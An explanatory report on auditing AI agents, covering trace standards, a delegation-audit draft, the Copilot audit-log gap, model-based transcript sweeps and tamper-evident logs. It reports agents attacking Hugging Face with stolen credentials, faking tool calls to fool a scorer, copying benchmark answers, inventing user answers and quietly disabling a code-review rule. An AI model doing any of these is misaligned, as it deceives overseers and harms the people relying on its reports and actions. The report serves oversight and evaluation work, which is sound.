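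Spans from different servers fit into one tree only if each request carries the IDs. Under a web standard named Trace Context, the calling program adds a `traceparent` header to its message, containing the trace ID and the ID of the caller's current span. The receiving program copies the trace ID, records the caller's span as the parent of its own, and puts its own span ID in the header of any message it sends on. If one program drops the header, the next usually starts a new trace, and a single request looks like two unrelated ones.

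Many operators store only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but an auditor investigating one payment needs the trace for that payment. If it is missing, the operator's sampling rule may have discarded it.

### What the AI conventions record

Traces are much easier to search if every program uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out names for AI systems, including these:

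| What an auditor wants to know | Field | When programs should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as a model call or a tool call | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Always |
| Company that supplied the model | `gen_ai.provider.name` | Always |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name` | If available |
| Model the caller asked for | `gen_ai.request.model` | If available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
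| Tokens read and written | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Text the model received | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Only if the operator turns it on |
| Standing instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Only if the operator turns it on |

According to the database company Greptime (2026), a tool call has the operation name `execute_tool`, and since version 1.41 of the conventions, the span's name must include the tool's name.

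The provider field can be wrong even though it is required. Many companies offer interfaces that work like OpenAI's, so the tracing software may record "openai" when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the two model names and the server's address. Programs should also record the ID the provider gave each response, so that an auditor can quote it when asking the provider for its own copy.

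Recording the text of prompts and outputs is off by default. A trace with default settings may therefore show that a model read 3,900 tokens and wrote 120 without showing any of the words. The text takes up space and often contains personal data, so operators have good reasons to leave it out. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends removing personal data before a log reaches storage, since anyone who opens the log could otherwise see it. But nobody can restore the removed data from the log later. At the joinery firm, a filter that deleted bank account numbers would also have deleted the evidence that the agent paid a different account from the one on the invoice.

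AWS also recommends keeping debugging logs for 7–14 days, operational logs for 30–90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Traces began as an engineering tool, so an operator could easily class them as debugging or operational logs and delete them before anyone suspects an incident.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished, and the project labels them "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganised how traces store conversations. Greptime explains that the earlier method recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search.

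OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tracing software not to switch to the new names by default, so that customers' searches keep working. As a result, two programs in the same firm may record the same fact under different names. An auditor who searches only for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss model calls that an older program recorded under `gen_ai.system`, and could wrongly conclude that they never happened.

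### A request with six spans

Suppose the joinery firm now has two agents. A coordinating agent takes requests from staff, and a buying agent places orders. Okafor asks the coordinating agent to order oak boards, and the firm's tracing software records six spans. A real run would contain more model calls.

| Span | Parent | Start | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:02:00 | Invoke coordinating agent, request from account *okafor* |
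| 2 | 1 | 10:02:01 | Model call by coordinating agent |
| 3 | 1 | 10:02:04 | Invoke buying agent |
| 4 | 3 | 10:02:06 | Tool call: search suppliers |
| 5 | 3 | 10:02:09 | Model call by buying agent |
| 6 | 3 | 10:02:13 | Tool call: pay |

To find out who asked for the payment, an auditor follows the parent links from span 6 to span 3 and then to span 1, which records Okafor's account.

Suppose another employee, Lindqvist, also asked the coordinating agent for boards at 10:02:02. Suppose too that the coordinating agent's server failed to forward the `traceparent` header for either request. Span 3 loses its parent link, and the buying agent's server puts spans 3 to 6 in a new trace. The same happens to Lindqvist's order. The auditor has two requests and two payments, with nothing to show which payment belongs to which request.

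| Question | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Whose request led to this payment? | Okafor's | Okafor's or Lindqvist's |
| Which agent called the buying agent? | The coordinating agent | The trace does not show it |
| How many payments did Okafor's request cause? | One | Unknown |
| Did the buying agent search before it paid? | Yes | Yes |
| Which model did the buying agent use? | Span 5 names it | Span 5 names it |

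The times don't show which request the buying agent was working for, because it started four seconds after Okafor's and two seconds after Lindqvist's. In a quiet hour the auditor could probably match the two halves by time, but a busy firm may have hundreds of requests in progress at once.

A less serious fault would remove the parent link from span 3 but keep the trace ID. The auditor would still know that the payment belonged to Okafor's request. But if five agents had worked on that request, the auditor could not tell which one had called the buying agent.

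Even the complete trace doesn't show why the buying agent chose its supplier. Spans 4 and 6 have the same parent, and their times show that the search came first, but nothing shows that the agent used the results. If the firm had turned on message recording, span 5 would contain the text the model received, including any search results. The auditor could then check whether the chosen supplier was in those results and what it charged.

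### Whose permission the last agent used

According to the payment gateway's log, the buying agent spent €620. Okafor may spend up to €500 on an order, while the coordinating agent, which serves the whole firm, has a credential that allows payments of up to €5,000. The payment broke the €500 limit if the buying agent was using Okafor's permission. If it was using the coordinating agent's permission, the payment was within the €5,000 limit, but Okafor had in effect used an agent to spend more than the firm allows. The trace doesn't show which permission applied, because a parent link records which operation started another, not what either was allowed to do.

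*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to record this. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, published it in May as an Internet-Draft. People use Internet-Drafts to submit ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. This one is an individual submission, not an adopted standard. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a meeting about forming a working group on the subject. A revised draft of the architecture followed in September, also as an individual submission.

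The draft has four types of record, which share an identifier so that an auditor can connect them. The last column applies them to the joinery firm and adds a change of permission after the payment.

| Type of record | What it captures | Joinery example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What a user asked for or approved | 10:02:00: Okafor asks for oak boards |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, for what and until when | 10:02:04: the coordinating agent lets the buying agent spend up to €500 for Okafor until 10:30 |
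| Action | What happened at the system that carried out the request | 10:02:14: the gateway pays €620 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | 10:05:00: a manager raises Okafor's limit to €700 |

From these records the auditor can tell that the buying agent was acting on Okafor's authority and that the limit at 10:02:14 was €500. An auditor who looked up Okafor's limit the next day would find €700 and might conclude that the payment was allowed. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat permission as something that changes during a run, and they want the records to show what it was at any moment.

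The sample records in the May draft would fail this kind of check if they came from a single run. In one, an agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar. In another, with the same trace ID, a user's approval adds that permission at 10:02. In a third, the agent gives a subagent permission to send email, but no other sample lists that permission for the agent. The samples are separate illustrations with provisional field names, so these mismatches are not errors in the design, but an auditor would look for similar ones in real records. The sample approval also has no field for the agent that receives the new permission, which a real record would need if several agents worked on a request.

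Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that a permission include a record of who has held it. Many websites use a standard called OAuth to give programs limited access through a token. Under the draft, the buying agent's token would list everyone who had held the authority, starting with Okafor, and no agent could remove or reorder earlier names. The existing `traceparent` header has no room for identity or permission, so the draft would extend it.

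The problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (September 2026 revision) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. Each company has records of its own part, but the user needs all three sets of records to find out which agent made the mistake and whom to ask for a refund.

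On an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked how the list of names would be preserved through a step that uses an ordinary password-like key or a browser cookie instead of OAuth. If the joinery firm's *finance-agent* credential is such a key, the list might end just before the payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design does not work if a service refuses to record events or if all the parties collude. The September revision lets each agent's operator run its own record store, which is simpler but requires more trust in that operator.

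Tracing also creates a privacy risk. An identifier that lets an auditor follow Okafor's order across four companies could let those companies learn which agents and people had worked on it, and roughly how large the task was. The draft suggests replacing the list of names with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves an organisation, while the original organisation keeps the key to the code. An auditor would then need that organisation's help to identify anyone.

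### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Tracing software and audit logs can record only the operations that developers have set them up to record. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents. When it reads a file, Microsoft's audit log should name that file. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that the log sometimes omitted the file.

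| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the problem at the Black Hat security conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the problem independently and reports it to Microsoft |
| 7 July | Microsoft marks his report as "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him that a full fix will arrive on 17 August and that he may publish from the 18th |
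| 14 August | Microsoft tells him it has no plans to inform customers |
| 19 August | Korman publishes his account |

The 2025 dates come mainly from Korman's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. The details of the Black Hat talk come from heise's *AI assistant* (2025), whose headline describes Copilot as falsifying logs. "Omission" is more accurate, because the log still had an entry for the conversation, but without the file's name. The effect may be much the same for an investigator. If an employee had used Copilot to read confidential plans before leaving for a competitor, searching the log for those plans could have found nothing.

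Korman found the gap by accident while trying to create log entries to test a feature that Pistachio was developing, which suggests that it also occurred in ordinary use. Nobody has published how many entries it affected. Korman warned that any organisation that had used Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security staff use to look up known flaws. It first told Korman that it issued these numbers only when customers had to take action. After he pointed out that its published policy was different, Microsoft replied that the flaw was not serious enough to qualify. Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. Customers did not have to install anything, but some would have wanted to know that they could not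 rely on older log entries, especially if they had used the log to show compliance with health privacy law.

The fix appears to work. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test, published on 22 August, in which the new audit entry listed the files Copilot had read. This single test by one author shows that Microsoft fixed the case Korman reported, but not that the log was complete in every other case.

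Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, separately found gaps in another part of the log. In Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents, some administrative actions produced no entries even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. An auditor therefore cannot use the documentation as evidence of what the log contains.

### What Microsoft's record contains now

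Microsoft lists the common fields in a current Copilot entry. They include the user, the time, the application, the agent's name and version, and the model's name, version and supplier. For each file, email or other item that Copilot used, the entry can give:

- its name, address and confidentiality label
- whether Copilot read, created or changed it
- whether the attempt succeeded, or which policy blocked it
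- whether Microsoft detected hidden instructions in the item that were meant to manipulate Copilot

The entry identifies each prompt and response by a number but does not contain their text. Customers can read the text elsewhere in Microsoft's compliance tools, so an auditor needs access to both places and must match the numbers. The listed fields also don't include the model's reasoning or a parent link like the one OpenTelemetry uses. If one agent called another to open a file, the auditor would have to infer the connection from other fields, such as the conversation and the time.

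Coverage also depends on who made the AI product. Microsoft logs its own Copilots as part of its standard audit service. For AI applications from other companies, customers must turn on logging and pay for each record, and Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days. If a firm's Copilot agent hands a task to another company's agent, the firm may therefore have a detailed log that stops at the handoff.

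Office 365 for IT Pros points out that detailed records can also be a burden. If an entry shows that Copilot opened a file while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit may demand to see that file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly.

### Comparing a trace with other systems' records

Auditors should compare the records made by an agent's own software with those kept separately by the systems it used. The outside ledger in the earlier trial worked this way and caught all 28 planted errors. AWS similarly recommends keeping CloudTrail, its log of requests to AWS services, alongside the agent's own traces.

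At the joinery firm, an auditor could take one day's payment spans and match them with the gateway's transfers by amount, payee and time. Suppose the traces contain 40 payments and the gateway's log contains 42 transfers that used the *finance-agent* credential. If the auditor can match 39 pairs, one payment in the traces has no matching transfer, and three transfers have no matching payment in the traces.

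The one payment without a transfer may have failed after the agent's software recorded the tool call. It could also be a false result, like those that METR found in the Hugging Face transcripts. The three transfers without a trace are more worrying. An auditor who looked only at the traces would have missed them. The firm's sampling rule may have discarded their traces, another program may have used the same credential, or the agent may have paid by a route that the tracing software did not cover. If the gateway's log is complete, the traces cover 39 of 42 transfers, or about 93% (own arithmetic).

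The amount, payee and time of a payment are better evidence for matching records than the trace ID, because the gateway observes them itself. A gateway can also store the trace ID that arrives with each request, but that ID comes from the agent's side, so a fault there could attach a payment to the wrong request. Kühlewind and Birkholz make the same distinction when they require services to record a request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent".

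Two records are independent only if one fault is unlikely to affect both. Office 365 for IT Pros describes three ways to retrieve Copilot's activity: the audit log, compliance records in users' mailboxes and a programming interface. All three come from Microsoft, and if Copilot fails to report a file it used, all three could omit it. Signing or chaining the entries would not prevent this omission, because it protects only entries that have already been written.

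Sometimes there is no second record to compare. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the audit log records a file-access entry. Korman explains that when Copilot opens the file for that person, the log records a Copilot entry instead. He thinks this is right, since the person did not open the file directly. But if the Copilot entry omits the file, a customer may have no other sign that anyone read it. Before connecting an agent to sensitive files, an organisation should ask whether the file store logs the agent's reads separately.

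Where no second record exists, the organisation can perform a known set of actions and check whether the log records them all. Staff might have an agent read 100 test files in varied ways and then look for 100 entries. If all of them appear, and the test reads resemble ordinary ones, the organisation can be 95% confident that the log misses fewer than about 3% of such reads (own arithmetic). The result covers only the kinds of request that staff thought to try. Copilot logged many file accesses correctly but omitted others, so a test that used only the kinds of access it logged correctly would have found no fault.

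## Using AI models to read the logs

A complete log in plain English is of little use if nobody has time to read it. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face case averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them once (own arithmetic). The investigators had six days. By the third visit, METR could send 400 million tokens a minute to OpenAI's models, fast enough to process the same text in under seven minutes.

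Ordinary search programs are even faster and cheaper, and they are the better choice when a rule is exact. At the joinery firm, a short program could compare the account number on each invoice with the account that received the money. It could not easily tell whether the agent's final message, "I checked the invoice against the purchase order", was true, because agents can word such a claim in many ways and the evidence may be anywhere in the transcript. A language model can search by meaning, but it makes mistakes that a search program doesn't.

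### How a classifier sweep works

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Investigators therefore divide long transcripts into windows and run the model over each one. A typical sweep has five steps:

1. Write a rubric, which is a set of instructions for deciding whether one specified behaviour is present.
2. Give the model the rubric and one window at a time. METR's investigators had the model list the most relevant entries, explain each one, assign it to a subcategory and rate its importance from 1 to 5, with a reason for the rating.
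3. Rank the hits by rating.
4. Read the highest-rated hits and a random sample of the others. METR's investigators gave much of this reading to a second AI agent, which also searched the surrounding transcripts and wrote up its conclusions.
5. Revise the rubric to deal with the mistakes, and run the sweep again.

Dividing a transcript into windows can separate a claim from the evidence against it. If an agent opens documents in the first window and writes its final message in the fourth, a model that sees only the fourth cannot check which documents the agent opened. One remedy is to attach the original instructions and a list of all tool calls to every window.

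In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a general question and refining it into a precise test by reading example transcripts. The joinery firm might start with "Did the agent claim to have made a check that it did not make?" The table uses invented results to show how reading transcripts might change the rubric.

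| What the reader finds | Change to the rubric |
|---|---|
| The model flagged "I will check the purchase order" | Count only claims about finished work |
| The model flagged "I could not open the purchase order" | Exclude messages that admit the specific gap |
| The model cleared a run in which the agent had opened another supplier's order | Require a tool call that opened the right document |
| The model flagged a run in which a subagent had opened the order | Add subagents' records before judging |

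Repeatedly revising a rubric on the same transcripts can produce one that works only on those transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise testing the final version on human-labelled transcripts that the team did not use for revisions. The test measures *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall*, the share of real cases that the model flags.

Which figure matters more depends on the purpose. A firm checking whether any coding agent deleted a database should favour recall, because deletions are rare and a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. If the firm wants to estimate how often agents do something, missed cases and false alarms will both distort the estimate.

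*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose of the analysis. Its example is a quality check on Cybench, a test with 40 hacking challenges. The researchers recorded that the agents knew they were solving security tasks, but that nobody had explicitly told them they were being evaluated. Without that context, a reader who saw an agent write "this is probably a test" could not tell whether the agent had guessed this or was repeating its instructions.

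### Test scores that the logs overturned

Much of the experience with these methods comes from researchers who test agents. A test usually records only whether the agent passed, and the logs can show that a pass or a failure did not mean what it seemed to. Kirgis and colleagues collected these examples:

| Test | What the logs showed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | Agents could look up later versions of the code in its history | Too high |
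| Cybench | Agents found the answers in online write-ups | Too high |
| HCAST (software tasks) | The scoring program had a bug | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | The scorer was too strict about numerical answers | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Several other examples come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues that runs agents on many tests and keeps the logs. Some of its web-browsing agents found the test's dataset on Hugging Face and copied the answers. Another agent was supposed to reproduce a scientific figure by running the code, but it read the result from a text file instead. The logs also contained harmful mistakes, such as customer-service agents refunding or charging customers more than twice the correct amount. A pass rate does not distinguish these mistakes from harmless ones.

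Kirgis and colleagues then examined one test in detail. τ-Bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent helps a simulated airline customer while following a written policy. The researchers used a strict score called pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. For one task it is

*pass^5 = C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5)*

where *n* is the number of attempts, *c* is the number of successes, and C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *n*. With exactly five attempts, an agent that succeeds four times scores zero. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

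The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often. They gave two models the policy, the transcript and the official answer, and asked whether each failure was the agent's fault. They then checked every task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

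That doubling comes almost entirely from the choice of tasks to remove. The two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks (own arithmetic), so removing that half of the test nearly doubled the score. The correction is still fair if the tasks really were faulty. But the search focused on tasks with very low success rates, so it was less likely to find tasks that gave agents unearned credit.

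The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer tried to talk the agent into breaking the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

### How often the judges were wrong

Kirgis and colleagues had checked every task by hand, so they could measure how well the models had judged the tasks. They also compared their list with one that a team at Amazon had made by hand.

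| Judge | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones and Sonnet flagged nine. They would be useful for choosing which tasks a person should read, but not which to remove. The human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so the list used to score the models is uncertain. It may also favour the models, because the researchers already had the models' results when they began their manual check.

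Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to judges like these. If models are too unreliable for people to trust their work, using more models to check it seems to repeat the problem. The researchers reply that finding one specified behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The high recall supports this for narrow questions. The researchers also argue that careful test design cannot replace reading the logs, because agents will find shortcuts that nobody expected.

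Software for this work became widely available in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues ran their judges with Docent, from Transluce. Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, is another tool for analysing transcripts. These tools do not yet share a standard log format, which makes it harder for one team to repeat another's analysis. Some members of Kirgis's team work for organisations that make these tools and so have an interest in wider use of log analysis, but the team published its rubrics and the judges' error rates.

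### Agents that oversell their work

Researchers have also used a rubric to assess what coding agents told their users in 8,600 real sessions, drawn from a public dataset and the researchers' own work. They defined overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports, when an accurate report was easily available. The definition does not require the agent to intend to mislead.

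The judge, Claude Opus 5, collected each claim the agent made about finished work, then looked for evidence in the tool calls, their results and the agent's reasoning. A claim counted as overselling if the transcript contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never tested. For example, "All tests pass" was overselling if the agent had not run any tests. The judge excused a claim only if the agent admitted the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit any issues" did not excuse a claim about tests the agent had skipped. A later correction did not cancel the original claim.

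Under the rubric, a case was severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. In one severe case, an agent had to ask the user a series of questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved them all as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new link on a web page as verified, although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The claim was probably true, because the agent had written the link and put the new version online.

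Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the sessions in the public dataset. In 1.9%, an agent severely weakened a check on its own work without permission. One agent removed the rule that another person must approve changes to the main copy of the code, added its changes and put the rule back. Anyone who inspected the settings afterwards would have found the rule in place, so an auditor would need the log of changes to the settings to see that it had been removed.

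These rates are probably cautious estimates. The researchers wrote the rubric to avoid false alarms among severe cases and told the judge to treat doubtful cases as not severe. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe finding, and could reject it. The researchers also found misleading omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something missing. But the rates may not apply to other workplaces. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had written unusually detailed rules for reviewing code.

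The figures are much lower than the 80.4% that Smyth and colleagues found, but their figure includes every misleading report on file reviews that agents had left incomplete. The 1.8% includes only the severe cases, across all kinds of coding session.

Even 1.8% is a high error rate for something people use as a record. At that rate, a company with 1,000 coding sessions a week would have about 18 severe cases weekly (own arithmetic). An auditor should treat an agent's summary as a list of claims to check against the tool calls. The summary is also good evidence of what the agent told the user, which matters if the user then acted on it.

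### METR's experience with analysis agents

The Hugging Face investigation was a much harder test, because the investigators did not know in advance what they were looking for. Their analysis agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, often managed large teams of subagents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The $400,000 in API credits came to roughly $300 per transcript (own arithmetic).

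The investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full set of transcripts. They had developed eight of them during their second visit and added four during the third. The results varied a great deal:

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
| Warning humans about other agents | Ten hits, of which three to six were real; no agent went through with it |
| Tampering with their own transcripts | At least 96 transcripts with false tool calls, and several known cases missed |
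| Manipulating their own chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence found |
| Large joint projects | The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis |
| Team structures | The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis |
| Evading automated security checks | The investigators had little time for the final results and reported examples from an earlier sweep |

For the last three behaviours, the models had read the transcripts, but people lacked the time to read the models' reports. METR adds that these reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. An organisation that plans to use analysis agents should therefore budget for computing and also limit the length of the agents' reports.

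**Missed evidence.** The first deception sweep did not detect the false tool calls. The investigators found some during later follow-up work on a deception sweep, and only then wrote the rubric about transcript tampering that led them to the 96 cases. One reason may be that the second visit's deception sweep asked about misleading humans, while the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer. The false calls were also hard to follow because much of the work happened in background processes. METR thinks this is the main reason that even the dedicated sweep missed some.

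One analysis agent invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. Another missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They also had an agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it found some real conflicts between agents, which the investigators had not asked about.

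GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case, it made a worse version of the same mistake. It suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

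The investigators also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was reading the evidence. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but were not confident that they would have recognised one. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk, although that model might have its own faults.

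METR's May 2026 report on frontier risk had already found that agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written clearer, better-calibrated reports. Better prompts helped somewhat. But nobody had enough time, and METR thinks a similar investigation in six days would have been "completely infeasible" without AI help.

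Both judgements can be right. Without the models, the investigators would have read only a tiny share of the transcripts and might never have found the false tool calls. The most reliable findings are those they could check in another way, such as by matching a message on the board to a tool call in a transcript. Anecdotes that people knew only from an agent's summary deserve more caution.

### When most alarms are false

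Even an accurate sweep produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent sessions, and 100 of them contain a serious problem. The sweep detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are real, or about 4.3%. At five minutes each, one person would need 174 hours to read all the flags. If the company reported the number of flags as the number of problems, it would overstate the true number by a factor of about 21. All figures in this part are this report's own calculations.

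The same sweep would be much more precise for a more common problem. If the problem occurred in 1.8% of sessions, as with severe overselling, the sweep would produce 1,620 real flags and 1,964 false ones, so about 45% would be real. A precision figure from one set of logs therefore doesn't carry over to another set where the behaviour is rarer. Half the tasks in the airline test were faulty, which made it much easier for the judges to achieve high precision.

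Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting the last few problems. If the sweep detected all 100 problems, only 4.8% of its flags would be real. If it still detected 90 but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, 47% would be real. A rate that low is harder to reach on long transcripts, because each window is another chance for a false alarm. With 20 windows in a session and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, about 2% of sessions without a problem would get at least one flag.

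A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real flags and rejects 90% of the false ones, 81 real and about 200 false flags remain, which one person could read in about 23 hours. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. They can make the same one, as the two analysis agents did when they excused the malicious change at Hugging Face.

### What a clean sample proves

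The company also needs to know what the sweep missed. It missed ten problem sessions among the 97,912 it did not flag. If staff carefully read 300 of the unflagged sessions, chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains any of the ten is only about 3%. Finding no problems in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the sweep missed none.

If a random sample of *n* cases contains no problems, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 sessions the limit is 1%, which here means up to about 980 missed problems. If the sweep found 90 problems and missed 980, it would have detected only 8% of them. An auditor can't tell from the clean sample whether the sweep detected 8% of the problems or 90%.

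To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed problems, staff would have to read about 25,000 sessions. They can read fewer by sampling only the sessions where serious problems can occur. If those are the sessions that move money, and 2,000 of them were not flagged, finding no problems in a sample of 300 would limit the number of missed problems to about 20. This limit would not apply to other kinds of sessions.

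Staff can measure detection more directly by planting known examples. If they add 50 realistic examples of the problem and the sweep flags 45, its detection rate for cases like these is probably between 79% and 96% (Wilson's method). Realistic examples are hard to make, however. METR's sweep found many crude false tool calls but missed more complicated ones, so a test that used only crude examples would have overstated how well the sweep worked.

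A random sample of unflagged sessions is still worth reading, because a person may notice a kind of problem that nobody put in the rubric.

### A procedure for a small team

A security team of two or three people could use the following procedure for a monthly review or after an incident. It combines the advice of Kirgis and colleagues with precautions against the errors METR found.

1. **Write one question for each sweep.** State the period, the agents it covers and what the team will do if the answer is yes. "Did an agent claim a check it had not made before a payment?" is specific enough to test, but "Did the agents behave badly?" is not.

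2. **Check the records before using a model.** Make sure they include the instructions, tool results, subagents' work and final messages. Compare the number of sessions or payments with a separate system's count. Note where the chain of thought is missing or unreadable, because the sweep can judge only the actions there.

3. **Use ordinary code for exact rules.** A program can list every payment to a new account, every deleted file and every change to a security setting. People should look at these results even if the model sees nothing wrong.

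4. **Read about 30 transcripts and draft the rubric.** Include some that look normal. For each rule, write down an example that counts and a similar one that doesn't.

5. **Prepare a test set.** Label at least 100 sessions by hand, including 50 with real or planted examples of the problem, and don't use them to revise the rubric. Have two people label some of the same sessions separately. If they often disagree, the rubric is too vague for a model to apply consistently.

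6. **Run the sweep with no tools available to the model.** A transcript may contain text that instructs its reader to do something, and a model with access to email or files might obey. The team should also check that its contracts and privacy rules allow it to send the logs to the model's provider.

7. **Require an exact quotation and line number for every flag.** A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear on that line, which removes many invented findings. The quotation can still be misleading out of context.

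8. **Match the number of flags to the time available.** With 20 hours and five minutes per flag, the team can read 240. If there are more, a model from a different company can argue against each flag, but it should see only the transcript and the rubric, not the first model's explanation. People should read all the most serious flags and a random sample of the rest, including some that the second model rejected.

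9. **Read part of the unflagged set.** Choose some sessions at random and more from the types that could cause the most harm. If a person finds a new kind of problem, write a separate rubric for it and sweep all the sessions again, as METR's investigators did with transcript tampering.

10. **Confirm serious findings in the original records.** A person should read the transcript before and after the flagged entry and look for the same event in a log that the agent could not write to. No one should face an accusation because of a model's summary alone.

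11. **Report the errors with the findings.** Give the number of sessions searched, flagged, read and confirmed, along with the results from the test set. Keep the rubric, the prompts, the exact model version and the rejected flags, so that another team can repeat the sweep and see where its answer differs.

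## Logs that show whether they have been altered

An altered log can mislead even a careful reader or a well-tested classifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks organisations that deploy agents to protect their logs and make them tamper-evident, so that any change leaves a visible sign. The basic mathematics for this is decades old, and using it adds very little delay. The method helps only if the agent cannot control the recorder and somebody other than the operator keeps a few of the log's cryptographic fingerprints.

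### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces fingerprints of 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new entry:

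*fingerprint(n) = H( fingerprint(n − 1) ‖ entry(n) )*

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the recorder joins the two pieces together.

Real fingerprints are too long to check by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new entry's amount and account ending, and keeps the last four digits of the result. The joinery firm's gateway logs four payments, and an employee later changes the second entry's account ending from 7741 to 3310.

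| Entry | Payment | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €620 to account 5512 | 6132 | 6132 |
| 2 | €4,800 to account 7741 (changed to 3310) | 2633 | 8202 |
| 3 | €75 to account 2080 | 3778 | 6417 |
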